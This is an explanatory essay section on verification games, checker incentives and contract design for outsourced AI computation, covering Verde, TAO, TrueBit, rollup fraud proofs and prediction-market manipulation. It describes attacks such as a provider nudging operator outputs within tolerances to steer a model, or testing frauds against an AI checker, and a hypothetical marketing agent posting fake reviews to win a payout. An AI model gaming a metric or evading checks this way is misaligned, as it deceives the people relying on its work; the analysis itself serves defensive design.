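Verification games are mainly used in rollups, which run transactions outside Ethereum to reduce the load on the main network, then report the results to a smart contract on Ethereum. An optimistic rollup uses optimistic settlement for these results, and a verification game decides any dispute. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the honest side is guaranteed to win under ideal conditions.

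The major optimistic rollups allow about seven days for a challenge. A computer can find an error much faster, but the long window guards against censorship. An attacker who has posted a false result could bribe the operators who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the honest challenger's moves, and win when the challenger's time runs out. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, the Ethereum community widely believes that such an attack could not last more than seven days, because by then users would agree to change the network's software to stop it. Under this rule, the retailer's provider would wait a week for 100 dollars. A shorter window would probably be enough for such a job, since bribing the operators for even a day would cost far more than 100 dollars.

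An attacker can also try to use up an honest party's time or money. Suppose it posts 1,023 false results for the same computation, each under a different name. An honest party that had to defeat them one at a time would need to play 1,023 games. A knockout tournament seems to solve this, because the false results would also eliminate each other and the correct one would need to win only ten matches.

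In a simple tournament, someone can enter on the side of the correct result, lie during the search and lose the match on purpose. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) prevents this by making each party commit at the start to a single hash that covers every state in its run. Parties with the same hash form a team. The referee can check every answer against the team's hash, so no member can depart from the committed history. As a result, an honest party's computing work grows at most logarithmically with the number of dishonest parties.

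BoLD, a dispute protocol for optimistic rollups, and *Dave* (2024), a later design, aim to keep delays and the cost of using the blockchain low. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that all such protocols assume at least one honest party is diligently watching for errors.

Designing a separate game for each kind of claim can also help. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) considers a dispute about whether a transaction belongs to a batch of 4,096. A general game that searches through the run of the checking program takes 21 moves per player. A game designed for this claim takes one step, provided the blockchain can check the whole Merkle proof in a single call. The paper also gives a winning strategy, formalised in Lean, that the honest player can follow without having to devise one.

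### When honest machines disagree

A blockchain's own programs are deterministic by design, but AI models usually are not. They run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so every addition can involve rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010, which is equally valid under the rules of the arithmetic.

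A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on its number of cores, its memory and its software. Two honest machines can therefore differ in the last digits of nearly every number. These differences are usually harmless, but a hash changes completely when a single digit changes, so the game would find a "first wrong step" between two honest parties. The referee would then rule for whichever party added in the same order as the referee. If a language model's top two candidates for the next word are almost tied, the machines may also choose different words, and their texts will diverge from there.

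Verde, by Arun and colleagues (February 2025), removes the differences with RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. An operator is one large operation on arrays of numbers, such as a matrix product, and running a language model takes thousands of them. RepOps computes the different entries of a matrix product in parallel, as usual, but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order. All machines that follow the same floating-point standard then get identical results.

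Verde's game has two phases, since an AI model's state is too large to hash after every step. The first phase is for disputes about training, which can take many thousands of steps. The providers save the model's state at widely spaced checkpoints and send hashes of these states to the referee, who identifies the first interval where the hashes differ. The providers then re-run only that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, repeating this until they narrow the dispute to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints per level, they re-run less than 6 percent of the training in total. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the saved states take a few hundred gigabytes.

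The second phase finds the first operator in that step on which the providers differ. Each provider sends a list of hashes, one for each operator, that covers the operation, its inputs and its outputs. The referee then handles one of three cases:

- The providers describe the operation itself differently. The referee knows the model and can see which description is correct.
- They report different inputs. The inputs come from an earlier operator or from the starting state, on which the providers agree, so a hash shows who has changed them.
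- They agree on everything except the output. Only in this case does the referee need to re-run the operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources that the whole model needs.

Arun and colleagues focus on training, but the second phase works for ordinary use of a model too.

Always adding in the same order slows computation because it leaves parts of the GPU idle. Arun and colleagues write in their introduction that large matrix products take under 30 percent longer, but their detailed benchmarks show about 35 percent on one GPU and 60 to 70 percent on another. A Llama model with one billion parameters took 58 percent longer to run and 67 percent longer to train on an A100, a data-centre GPU. On a T4, a smaller GPU, it took more than three times as long to run. The model with 8 billion parameters took about twice as long to run, even on a larger A100. Another method, by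 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), computes at higher precision and records how it rounded. It slows training less, but according to Arun and colleagues it produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Even with this overhead, re-running takes much less computing than proving. Two providers that each take 1.6 times as long use 3.2 times the computing of one ordinary run, whereas FlashProve and Sable use 41 to 94 times. If the retailer's model had a similar overhead, a challenger could re-run 100 of the reviews for about a cent, compared with 31 cents for proofs of those 100 labels. But proofs require no challenger or dispute window. The whole-number models used by FlashProve and Sable would also make a verification game possible without RepOps, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order.

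Verde's RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and with models that run on a single GPU, while companies usually run large models at lower precision on many GPUs. The referee can't yet be a smart contract, because Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic and a single operator may need dozens of megabytes of memory. The retailer or someone it trusts would have to be the referee.

### Accepting small differences

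*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and lets machines' results differ within limits. The provider runs the model with its usual software and some standard settings that make runs more repeatable. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, these settings added 0.3 percent to the running time.

Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes commitments to the weights, to the list of operators and to a set of tolerances for each operator. In a dispute, the provider divides the model into slices, and the challenger re-runs them and names the first slice whose output differs from the challenger's result by more than the tolerance. They repeat this within that slice until one operator is left. For Qwen3-8B this took 13 rounds when each round halved the model. Across the four models in the study, the challenger's computation for the disputes ranged from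 0.39 to 1.24 times that of a single pass through the model.

TAO needs to distinguish honest rounding from tampering, and it has two kinds of limit for this. The first comes from theory. When a machine adds n numbers one after another, and each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, the total error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

This worst case occurs only if all the errors point the same way. If they are independent and average out to zero, the error is smaller than

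4 × √(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

in at least 99.93 percent of cases. For a sum of 4,097 numbers, the second bound is 16 times tighter. The researchers use it as their theoretical limit.

Real errors are smaller than the theoretical bounds, so the researchers also measured them. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operator, and multiplied them by three to allow for error. For language models, the resulting empirical thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than these bounds.

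Yao, Su and colleagues tested the limits by simulating a cheating provider that knew everything about the system. It made tiny changes to each operator's output, always within the limits, to push the model towards a different answer. Under the theoretical bounds, up to 2.4 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded, and the rate was highest for answers the model was already fairly likely to give. With the worst-case formula, the success rate would have been as high as 12.6 percent. Under the empirical thresholds, no attack succeeded on any of the three models tested, and none of 1,000 honest runs led to a false accusation. These attacks covered 1,250 targets, so a true success rate of about 0.2 percent could easily have gone unnoticed, and a different method of attack might do better.

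Because of the tighter limits, some disputes need a committee vote. If the provider's output for the last operator falls outside the theoretical bound, a proof for that one operator can settle the dispute. If it falls within the bound but outside the empirical threshold, TAO sends it to a committee, whose members each re-run the operator and vote. The outcome is reliable only if most of them are honest, so for these disputes TAO gives up the main advantage of a verification game, which is that one honest party is enough. But the committee has the narrow task of comparing numbers with a published threshold, and anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat the comparison and expose a false vote.

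The retailer might rarely need the committee. Its main risk is a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, and Yao, Su and colleagues expect such a swap to fall far outside even the theoretical bounds. The subtle attack takes more computing than an honest run, so it would appeal only to someone who profits from changing particular answers, such as a manufacturer that wants its bad reviews labelled as good.

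TAO also needs a rule for near-ties, because rounding within the limits can still change which label scores highest. The contract can specify this rule in advance, such as picking the label that comes first alphabetically. New types of GPU may require new measurements, because their rounding could exceed the old thresholds and lead to disputes between honest parties. Like every game in which challengers re-run the computation, TAO works only if they have access to the model. The retailer's model is open, so challengers already have access, but a company with a secret model would have to give access to selected challengers.

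### Choosing between two models

So far, the contract has named the model, and the dispute has been about whether the provider ran it. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first posted October 2025) extends refereed delegation to a client who wants to know which of two models makes fewer errors. The client has few resources and consults two competing experts, one of whom is honest.

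The motivating example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest version of the protocol, the client draws a random sample of cases and asks both experts for each model's prediction and for the true answer. If the experts agree on everything, the client can use their answers, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the client checks one disputed value itself, by running a model or doing one experiment. The expert who got it wrong is dishonest, so the client relies on the other for the remaining values.

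A random sample cannot reliably show which of two models is better when both are almost always right, since it may contain none of their errors. In a more elaborate protocol, the experts help the client sample from the cases where the models disagree, in a way that exposes cheating. When all cases are equally likely, the client chooses, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, where ε can be as small as the client likes. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the better model errs in 2 percent of cases, the chosen model errs in at most 2.2 percent. The client still checks at most one true answer.

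Reaching this precision can take the experts many queries. If they know nothing about the models in advance, the honest one may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that no general protocol can avoid this growth. The method also needs a true answer for the client to look up. The retailer could use the method to choose a labelling model if it accepted a careful human reading of a review as the truth, but to choose the fairer of two summaries it would need someone who could say which one was fairer.

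### What the retailer could settle this way

The first duty in the retailer's contract, running the named model on all the reviews, suits a verification game well. The provider publishes the labels and commits to its run. A challenger re-runs the model on some of the reviews, either with the same reproducible software or allowing for differences within TAO's tolerances. If a label differs, the challenger can name that review, so the search only has to cover the operators that produced its label.

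A verification game can also settle a dispute over the second duty, delivering code that passes the tests. Running a test suite is a computation, so if it is too long for a smart contract to run, the two sides can narrow their disagreement about the outcome to one instruction.

A game can even settle parts of the third duty. If the summary states that 38 percent of the reviews complain about late deliveries, a program can count the labels, and the parties can dispute the count. But a summary can be slanted even when every figure in it is correct. The draft that opens with late deliveries and leaves the low prices to the last line may contain no false sentence, in which case the game has no first wrong step to find. Any fault would lie in the selection and order of the facts, which the players can't judge once they have narrowed the dispute to a single sentence.

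The retailer could appoint an AI model to score the summary, as in the travel contract, and a verification game could then confirm that the model gave it a 7. But Allen and colleagues note that showing a program ran correctly on its input doesn't show that the program reflects what its user wanted. Two honest judges who disagree about fairness share no rule δ that the referee could apply. Even debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, ends with a judge's opinion.

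## Why anyone would check the work

A verification game can expose a false result only if somebody has re-run the computation and noticed the error. Re-running costs money, and a checker who finds nothing wrong usually earns nothing. Checking is therefore unprofitable when providers are nearly always honest, but if nobody checks, providers can profit by cheating.

Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena described this problem, now known as the verifier's dilemma, in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). According to Truebit, the company Teutsch founded, they argued that the nodes of a blockchain are rational rather than honest, and may have no incentive to verify blocks they didn't create. On Bitcoin, the nodes that compete to add blocks are supposed to verify each other's blocks without pay, and a node that stops to verify can fall behind the others. Teutsch and Reitwießner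 blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's ledger on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the network.

### The inspection game

Suppose a provider saves g by cheating but loses its fee and deposit, together worth S, if a checker catches it. The checker pays k to check a result and earns R if it finds an error. Each cell lists the provider's gain and then the checker's, compared with an honest job that nobody checks.

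| | Provider is honest | Provider cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | 0, −k | g − S, R − k |
| Checker doesn't | 0, 0 | g, 0 |

If S is larger than g and R is larger than k, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A provider that always cheats attracts checkers, and their checking makes honesty the better choice. Once providers are honest, checkers stop, and cheating becomes the better choice again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

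Let a be the chance of a check and c the chance of cheating. The provider is indifferent when g − a × S = 0, and the checker when c × R − k = 0, so

a = g / S and c = k / R

With g = $10, S = $1,000, k = $1 and R = $100, the chance that a result is wrong and the chance that it is checked are both 1 percent. The chance that a result is wrong and gets accepted is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99 percent.

Raising the penalty S to 10,000 dollars cuts checking to 0.1 percent but leaves cheating at 1 percent, so slightly more wrong results get through than before. If checkers kept checking 1 percent of results, cheating would lose a provider 90 dollars on average, so providers would stop. Checkers would then find nothing and drop out until checks were rare enough for cheating to break even again. Cheating has to be just common enough to make checking worthwhile, so its rate depends only on k and R.

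| | Results checked | Results falsified | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1% | 1% | 0.99% |
| Penalty S ten times as high | 0.1% | 1% | 0.999% |
| Reward R ten times as high | 1% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| Both ten times as high | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0999% |
| Cost of checking k a hundredth | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0099% |

This result assumes that R stays the same when S rises. In many designs the challenger's reward comes out of the provider's deposit, so the two rise together and a larger deposit does reduce cheating. Even then, a larger deposit can let more false claims through. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) gives the example of a rollup that holds a billion dollars. A check costs 1 dollar, whoever posts a false claim loses a deposit of a million, and a checker that misses one loses 100,000. With so much to steal, the single checker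 checks 99.9 percent of claims. In the paper's formulas, a deposit of 10 million would make false claims about nine times rarer but make the checker ten times as likely to skip a claim, so false claims would get through slightly more often.

Extra checkers don't help in this model either. The chance that at least one of them checks has to leave the provider indifferent between cheating and being honest, so that chance stays the same however many checkers there are, and each one checks less often. They also have to share the reward, so cheating has to be more common for checking to be worthwhile. In the billion-dollar example, going from one checker to twelve raises the rate of false claims from 0.9 to 5.3 per million.

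The game also assumes that a check always reveals an error, that both sides know the odds, and that checkers care only about money. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) adds the option of challenging without having checked, and still finds mixed equilibria. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than their model, because some checkers are altruistic or care about their reputation. Others would be harmed by a false result themselves. If a checker loses h by accepting one, the rate of cheating falls to k / (R + h).

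### Planting errors on purpose

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a general version of the dilemma. It assumes that checkers report only "success" or "fail", that honest work always passes, and that checking takes effort. Then no scheme of rewards and penalties has an equilibrium in which the provider and the checkers are all honest every time. If the provider never cheats, "success" is always the right report, so a checker can save effort by reporting it without checking.

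TrueBit gets round this by making honest providers submit wrong answers now and then. Its designers considered two simpler schemes first. Paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, and paying them for the errors they find works only if they expect to find some. So TrueBit guarantees that there will be errors:

1. The provider chooses a secret random string and posts its hash.
2. It does the task and posts the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong.
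3. The next block on the blockchain supplies a second random value. Combined with the secret string, it tells the provider, and nobody else, which answer to put forward. In about one task in a thousand, this is the wrong one.
4. Checkers decide whether to challenge, and keep their decisions sealed until the dispute window closes.
5. The provider reveals its secret string. If the error was planted, the challengers share a jackpot and the client gets the right answer. If there was no planted error, the provider and the challenger play a verification game.

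A checker now expects to earn a thousandth of the jackpot on every task, even if no provider ever cheats. If checking costs 1 dollar, a jackpot of 1,000 dollars covers the cost for a single checker, who then has no financial reason to stop checking.

Clients pay for the jackpots through a tax on each task, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated at 500 to 5,000 percent of the task's cost. Running the retailer's model costs about 60 cents in computing, so the tax would be between 3 and 30 dollars. At the top of that range, the retailer could buy a proof of every label instead. The estimate is high partly because the fund has to attract several checkers to each task, and they may want extra pay because jackpots are an irregular income.

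### Attacks on the jackpot

A provider could try to win jackpots without checking anything by submitting wrong results for every task and challenging them under another name, hoping that some of the errors turn out to be planted. TrueBit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot per task plus the cost of a verification game. With a 1,000-dollar jackpot, the provider would lose about 999 deposits for each jackpot it won, so even a deposit of a few dollars makes the scheme unprofitable. The deposit rule also stops a pool of checkers from challenging everything.

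A provider that has cheated might challenge itself to win back its deposit. TrueBit gives challengers at most half of the deposit, so the provider still loses at least half.

A checker that finds a planted error could also challenge it under many names to take a larger share of the jackpot. To prevent this, the total payout halves with each additional challenger. If there are n challengers and the full jackpot is J, they share

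J / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose the jackpot J is 1,000 dollars and one other checker has found the error. A checker that challenges once gets half of 500 dollars, or 250. If it challenges under two names, it gets two thirds of 250 dollars, or 167. But the rule reduces honest checkers' payouts just as much. If three of them find the same error, each gets 83 dollars, so the jackpot would have to be 12,000 dollars to cover their costs.

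The halving rule also lets an attacker scare checkers off. After finding a planted error, the attacker challenges it a hundred times and reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. If the other checkers conclude that the work no longer pays and leave, the attacker can get a false result accepted. Teutsch and Reitwießner answer that checkers should keep picking tasks at random, whatever happened to the last jackpot. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that someone notices a false result would then be above 99 percent. This defence depends on checkers following the advice, and they have less reason to follow it after an attack has wiped out their earnings.

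Other weaknesses emerged after the first version of the design. A provider could announce its secret string early to show that its answer contained no planted error, so that nobody would check it. TrueBit's patch gives half of the provider's deposit to anyone who reports the leak, destroys the other half, and restarts the task with a new provider. A provider with a planted error could also submit two wrong answers, knowing that checkers would lose interest after the jackpot. The patched version makes checkers decide which answer to challenge before they know which one the provider will put forward.

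Checkers who agree to share the work are harder to stop. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* calls it impossible to discourage such pools in TrueBit's original design. The pools do no harm as long as some member does each check properly, but a dishonest member can exploit the others' trust.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, study who should get the reward when a provider really cheats. If only the first challenger is paid, the provider can try to challenge itself first under another name. Honest checkers then bear the cost of finding the fraud and receive nothing. The alternative is to pay every valid challenger and destroy part of the provider's deposit. Suppose the deposit is 100 dollars, ten challengers share 80, and four of them belong to the provider. The provider recovers 32 dollars and loses 68,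 and each honest challenger gets 8. If the full 80 dollars went to the first challenger and that challenger belonged to the provider, the provider would lose only 20.

This works only if the provider controls a limited share of the challengers, which Lee and colleagues assume is less than half. Where new identities cost little, a provider could create hundreds. TrueBit's halving rule was meant to solve this problem, but it discourages honest checkers from joining. An equal split rewards anyone who can pose as several people.

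### Paying for the checking itself

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* replaces jackpots with steady pay. The client asks for two or more providers, and the contract draws them at random from a pool. Each provider does the whole task and earns the same fee. If their answers differ, they play verification games. Since each provider has to submit an answer, none can get paid for just saying "success".

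The providers could still copy from each other. To prevent this, each provider has to mix a secret string into its record of the computation and submit a randomly chosen piece of that record. A provider that wants someone else to do its work has to share the secret, and whoever knows the secret can report it and collect half of the provider's deposit.

An attacker succeeds only if it controls every provider drawn for the task and no outsider challenges the result. If it controls a sixth of the pool, the chance of drawing only its own providers is at most 2.8 percent with two providers and 0.46 percent with three. For the retailer's model run, each extra provider would add about 60 cents of computing plus the cost of the record, which is well below TrueBit's tax. According to the proposal, however, pools that share answers could be more dangerous here than in the original TrueBit, because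 outsiders have less reason to double-check.

**Random audits** avoid the expense of doing every task twice. In the inspection game the checker decides case by case whether a check is worthwhile, but a client or a contract can commit to a rate in advance. With the starting values above, checking 1.1 percent of results costs 1.1 cents per task and makes cheating unprofitable. In the equilibrium, the checker checks almost as often, yet 1 percent of results are false. Committed audits differ because they continue even when they find nothing.

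But an auditor with a fixed wage can skip the work and report that everything is fine, so somebody has to test the auditors. In the scheme that *Looking for Attention* proposes for rollups, a contract occasionally picks a checker and asks for two hashes that combine into the one the provider posted. A checker that has re-run the transactions knows them, and one that doesn't answer in time pays a penalty. If N checkers each save m per period by not doing their job, the penalty is P, and a test takes place in a share t of periods, they all keep working when

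m ≤ t × P / N

Suppose running a checker's computer costs 600 dollars a month, or 14 cents for every ten minutes. With ten checkers and a penalty of 498 dollars, holding a test in 0.28 percent of the ten-minute periods is enough to keep them working. Each checker then faces a test about every 25 days. A dishonest provider that could rig the draw to avoid tests on its false claims would gain nothing, because the tests on honest claims keep the checkers at work.

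Mamageishvili and Felten propose a similar test in which the checker has to compute the result to find out whether it must respond. The system can pay for the response. If tests are rare and payments are large, the average cost approaches the cost of the checking.

These tests show that a checker has the right data, but it may have copied the data from someone else. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, examine schemes that pay checkers for proving they have executed a rollup's transactions. One operator can do the work once and claim the reward under several names. Let c be the cost of running a node, d the cost of claiming under an extra name, and A the number of independent operators. If the total reward doesn't shrink as names are added, an equilibrium with one name per operator requires

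A ≤ 1 + 2d / c

If an extra name costs a tenth as much as a node, A is at most 1.2, so the money supports only one operator. That operator can add names for less than a newcomer would spend to set up a computer.

Anchuri and colleagues apply this to Arbitrum One, a large rollup, using a scheme called TRACE that requires a separate proof for every name. At the default setting, an extra name costs 91 cents an hour, which supports at most two independent operators. Requiring operators to prove 16 times as much data raises the limit to 29 but makes proofs more expensive for honest operators. Alternatively, reducing the total reward when the number of names exceeds the rollup's target could support 30 operators at the original cost.

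Zhao and colleagues combine planted errors with payments that depend on how each checker's report compares with the others'. No one has to know the right answer. The method guarantees that a checker does best by checking honestly if the other checkers do too, but like a vote, it can fail if too many of them don't.

For a small job, the client is often the best checker. It doesn't need a bounty because it loses the fee if it pays for a bad result. The retailer can re-run 100 randomly chosen reviews for about a cent. If a successful challenge gets its 100 dollars back, this check is worthwhile even if the rate of cheating is only 0.01 percent. The retailer may as well check every job automatically, which would commit it to checking just as an audit rule would. Teutsch and Reitwießner didn't rely on clients to check because a client may lack the computing power or the motivation, and because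 other people may later depend on a result they had no chance to check.

### What a lack of challenges can show

Rollups are the main source of evidence, since they have used optimistic settlement for large sums. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* reports that the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured more than 30 billion dollars in February 2025. Their checkers face the dilemma. Anchuri and colleagues note that checkers typically earn nothing while all claims are correct, and that Arbitrum requires a stake of at least 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, to post a competing claim.

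But a record without challenges would be hard to interpret. As Mamageishvili and Felten point out, a silent checker may have found the claim to be true or may not have looked. A few years without fraud would not show whether checkers were looking, either. At Arbitrum's pace of roughly one claim an hour, the false-claim rates in Mamageishvili and Felten's example would produce one false claim every 125 years with a single checker, and one about every 20 years with twelve.

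There is even less evidence for AI work. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the optimistic protocols deployed in Arbitrum and Optimism had not yet been applicable to machine-learning computations, probably because updating the hashes after every change to memory takes too much work. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of opML, an optimistic protocol designed for AI models, in which the provider cheats with a constant probability in equilibrium. That result comes from theory, as in the inspection game, not from observed disputes.

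### Cheap AI checkers

AI agents can now inspect code or look for suspicious labels at very little cost, which lowers k. If a check costs 1 cent instead of 1 dollar, the inspection game predicts cheating in 0.01 percent of cases instead of 1 percent. The dilemma remains, because the theorem of Zhao and colleagues holds for any cost above zero, but it may become too small to matter. They observe that blockchain nodes might verify simple blocks even when it is slightly irrational, because doing so costs almost nothing.

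An AI checker saves money mainly on inspecting finished work. It doesn't make re-running a model cheaper, because re-running one over 2 million tokens takes the same computing whether a person or an agent orders it. But an inspection can miss things. If the checker catches a share d of frauds, the equilibrium rate of cheating becomes k / (d × R). A checker that costs 1 cent and catches half of all frauds would still keep cheating down to 0.02 percent.

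This calculation treats d as fixed, but a provider can often buy the same checker, run it on its own work, and submit only the frauds that pass. The checker will then catch almost none of them, and a hundred agents built on the same model may all miss the same faults. Catching these frauds takes a better and probably more expensive check, so k should be the cost of that check.

Checking the retailer's summary properly means reading a good sample of the reviews and comparing them with it. Suppose this takes an hour and costs 30 dollars. A checker who finds the summary slanted earns the 100-dollar reward only if a judge agrees. If the judge agrees 60 percent of the time, checking breaks even only when half of all summaries are slanted. The share has to be higher still if the checker loses a deposit when the judge disagrees.

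## Obligations that call for judgement

Two honest judges may rule differently on the retailer's summary. Most other conditions in a contract don't have this problem. They fall into three kinds, depending on how an honest person would find out whether they hold:

- A computation that anyone can re-run. Whether the named model labels review 4,812 "negative" follows from the model, its settings and the text of the review.
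- A fact about the outside world. Whether a parcel arrived by Friday has one true answer, but an oracle has to supply it. If two honest observers disagree, better evidence should bring them together.
- A contested judgement, such as whether the summary is fair. Honest people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the answer.

A verification game can find a wrong step only because both sides follow the same rule, but judges may follow different ones. Suppose two judges both give a provider's summary 9 out of 10 for accuracy, 8 for coverage and 3 for order. The first weights these at 50, 40 and 10 percent and gets 8.0. The second weights them at 30, 30 and 40 percent and gets 6.3. If payment requires at least 7, the provider gets paid only under the first judge's weights. Neither judge has made an arithmetic mistake, so a referee that re-ran every step would find no error in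 either total.

The contract could fix the weights in advance, but judges would then disagree about the scores. One judge might give the summary's order a 3 because it opens with late deliveries, while another might give it a 7 because a manager wants to read about problems first. Scoring the order is a smaller question than judging fairness, but there is still no rule that a referee could apply to settle it.

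Careful drafting can replace a judgement with a computation, such as "a named model with a fixed prompt scores the summary at least 7", or with a fact, such as "the retailer's head of marketing has signed it off". The travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues did this by using a recorded rating to stand for a hotel's suitability. Such a contract enforces the substitute, which may differ from what the client wanted.

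### Moving the thing that is measured

Facts look safer than judgements, provided the oracle is honest. But a party may be able to change the fact itself.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract on Polymarket, a platform where people bet on future events. The contract pays 1 dollar if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. An oracle supplies the price by averaging across the major exchanges. A trader who has bought the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level, and the oracle will accurately report the manipulated price.

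The contract launched in February 2026. In the ten seconds before each close, net order flow on Binance, the largest exchange, rose by about 50 percent. The researchers identified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late flow, about 1,600. In normal windows, a side with a market-implied chance of at least 90 percent just before the close lost 1 percent of the time. Such a side lost 34 percent of the time when a late push ran against it. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders did not reflect news.

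In those windows, 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets made $8.2 million over two months, but they broke even elsewhere. Dai and colleagues identified these wallets by their profits, so the group may include some lucky traders. The overturned bets are stronger evidence, because the researchers picked the windows without looking at who won.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and the averaging window soon became the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. The researchers compared 79-day periods before and after the switch. The 921 wallets they identified as manipulators in the first period made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the second. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose the wallets for their earlier gains, but late pushes also stopped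 overturning likely outcomes.

An agent can profit by manipulating a measured quantity whenever doing so costs less than the contract pays out. Suppose the retailer promises a marketing agent 200 dollars if a product's average rating is at least 4.5 stars at noon on Friday. The product has 40 reviews averaging 4.4, so eight fake five-star reviews would be enough. Averaging the rating over a week would help less than it did with Bitcoin. Bitcoin's price tends to fall back once the buying stops, but a fake review stays up until someone removes it, so the agent would only have to post its reviews earlier. The retailer would do better to count only reviews from confirmed buyers, which cost more to fake.

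### What the parties know but cannot prove

Economists were studying the gap between observability and verifiability before Szabo wrote about it. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore analyse a buyer and a seller who both learn the value and cost of their trade but can't prove them to an outsider. Their contract can't make the price depend on either, so they can only fix terms that a court can apply, and renegotiate later. Each side then tends to invest too little, because the other captures part of the gain.

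Suppose the provider could spend another 10 dollars on the summary and make it worth 18 dollars more to the retailer. Both would recognise the improvement, but the contract can't reward it. If the provider expects to bargain afterwards and get half of the added value, it would receive 9 dollars for spending 10, so it leaves the summary as it is.

A contract can sometimes get the parties to reveal what they both know. Moore and Rafael Repullo showed how in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988), and a smart contract could run such a procedure. Suppose the retailer wants the right to publish the summary, and both sides know the right is worth 50 dollars if the summary is fair and 10 dollars if it is slanted. The agreed price for a fair summary is 40 dollars.

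1. The retailer either declares the summary fair and pays 40 dollars, or declares it slanted, pays nothing and gives up the right to publish.
2. If the retailer declares it slanted, the provider can accept this or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the retailer pays a fine of 50 dollars. It can then buy the right for 30 dollars. If it buys, the provider receives the fine as well as the price. If it declines, the contract destroys the fine and the provider has to pay a fine of 50 dollars too.

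If the retailer calls a fair summary slanted, the provider can safely challenge, because once the retailer has paid the fine, it does better to buy a summary worth 50 dollars for 30. The retailer ends up 30 dollars worse off than if it had never made the deal, whereas telling the truth would have earned it 10. If the summary really is slanted, the retailer won't pay 30 dollars for something worth 10, so the provider has no reason to challenge. Both therefore tell the truth without a judge taking part.

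This mechanism depends on both sides knowing the truth and knowing that the other knows it. Philippe Aghion and colleagues proved in 2012 that even tiny doubts about this can stop the mechanism from producing truthful answers. In a contested judgement the doubts are large. If the retailer believes the summary is slanted and the provider believes it is fair, the provider will challenge, the retailer will decline to buy, and each will lose 50 dollars even though both answered honestly.

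### Flexible terms and rigid ones

Most human contracts leave gaps, and people rely on norms and courts to fill them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to such a contract, because neither specifies the right behaviour in every situation. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI systems that can fill these gaps the way people do.

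A provider with that ability might warn the retailer about a rare but dangerous product fault even if no clause required it to. The escrow contract can only follow its code or pass the question to a judge.

Jeremy Sklaroff argues in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) that inflexibility makes smart contracts expensive in ways their supporters overlook. A vague term such as "reasonable care" spares the parties from working out every contingency in advance, and they can adapt to new circumstances by waiving or changing terms. Karen Levy adds in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (2017) that people also use contracts to manage relationships. They leave some terms vague on purpose, include others that no court would enforce, and overlook breaches they could punish. For example, a client may phone a regular supplier that delivers a day late instead of penalising it. A smart contract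 that takes the supplier's deposit one minute after the deadline makes forgiveness harder, because the client then has to send the money back.

There is also a good case for rigid terms. In the hold-up experiment of Yao, Yang and colleagues, sellers invested only when the buyer couldn't reopen the price. Hart and Moore themselves argued in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) that when terms are flexible, each side feels entitled to the best outcome the terms allow, and a disappointed party puts in less effort where nobody can prove it. Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder later found this pattern in experiments with people. It may not carry over to AI agents, which need not feel aggrieved.

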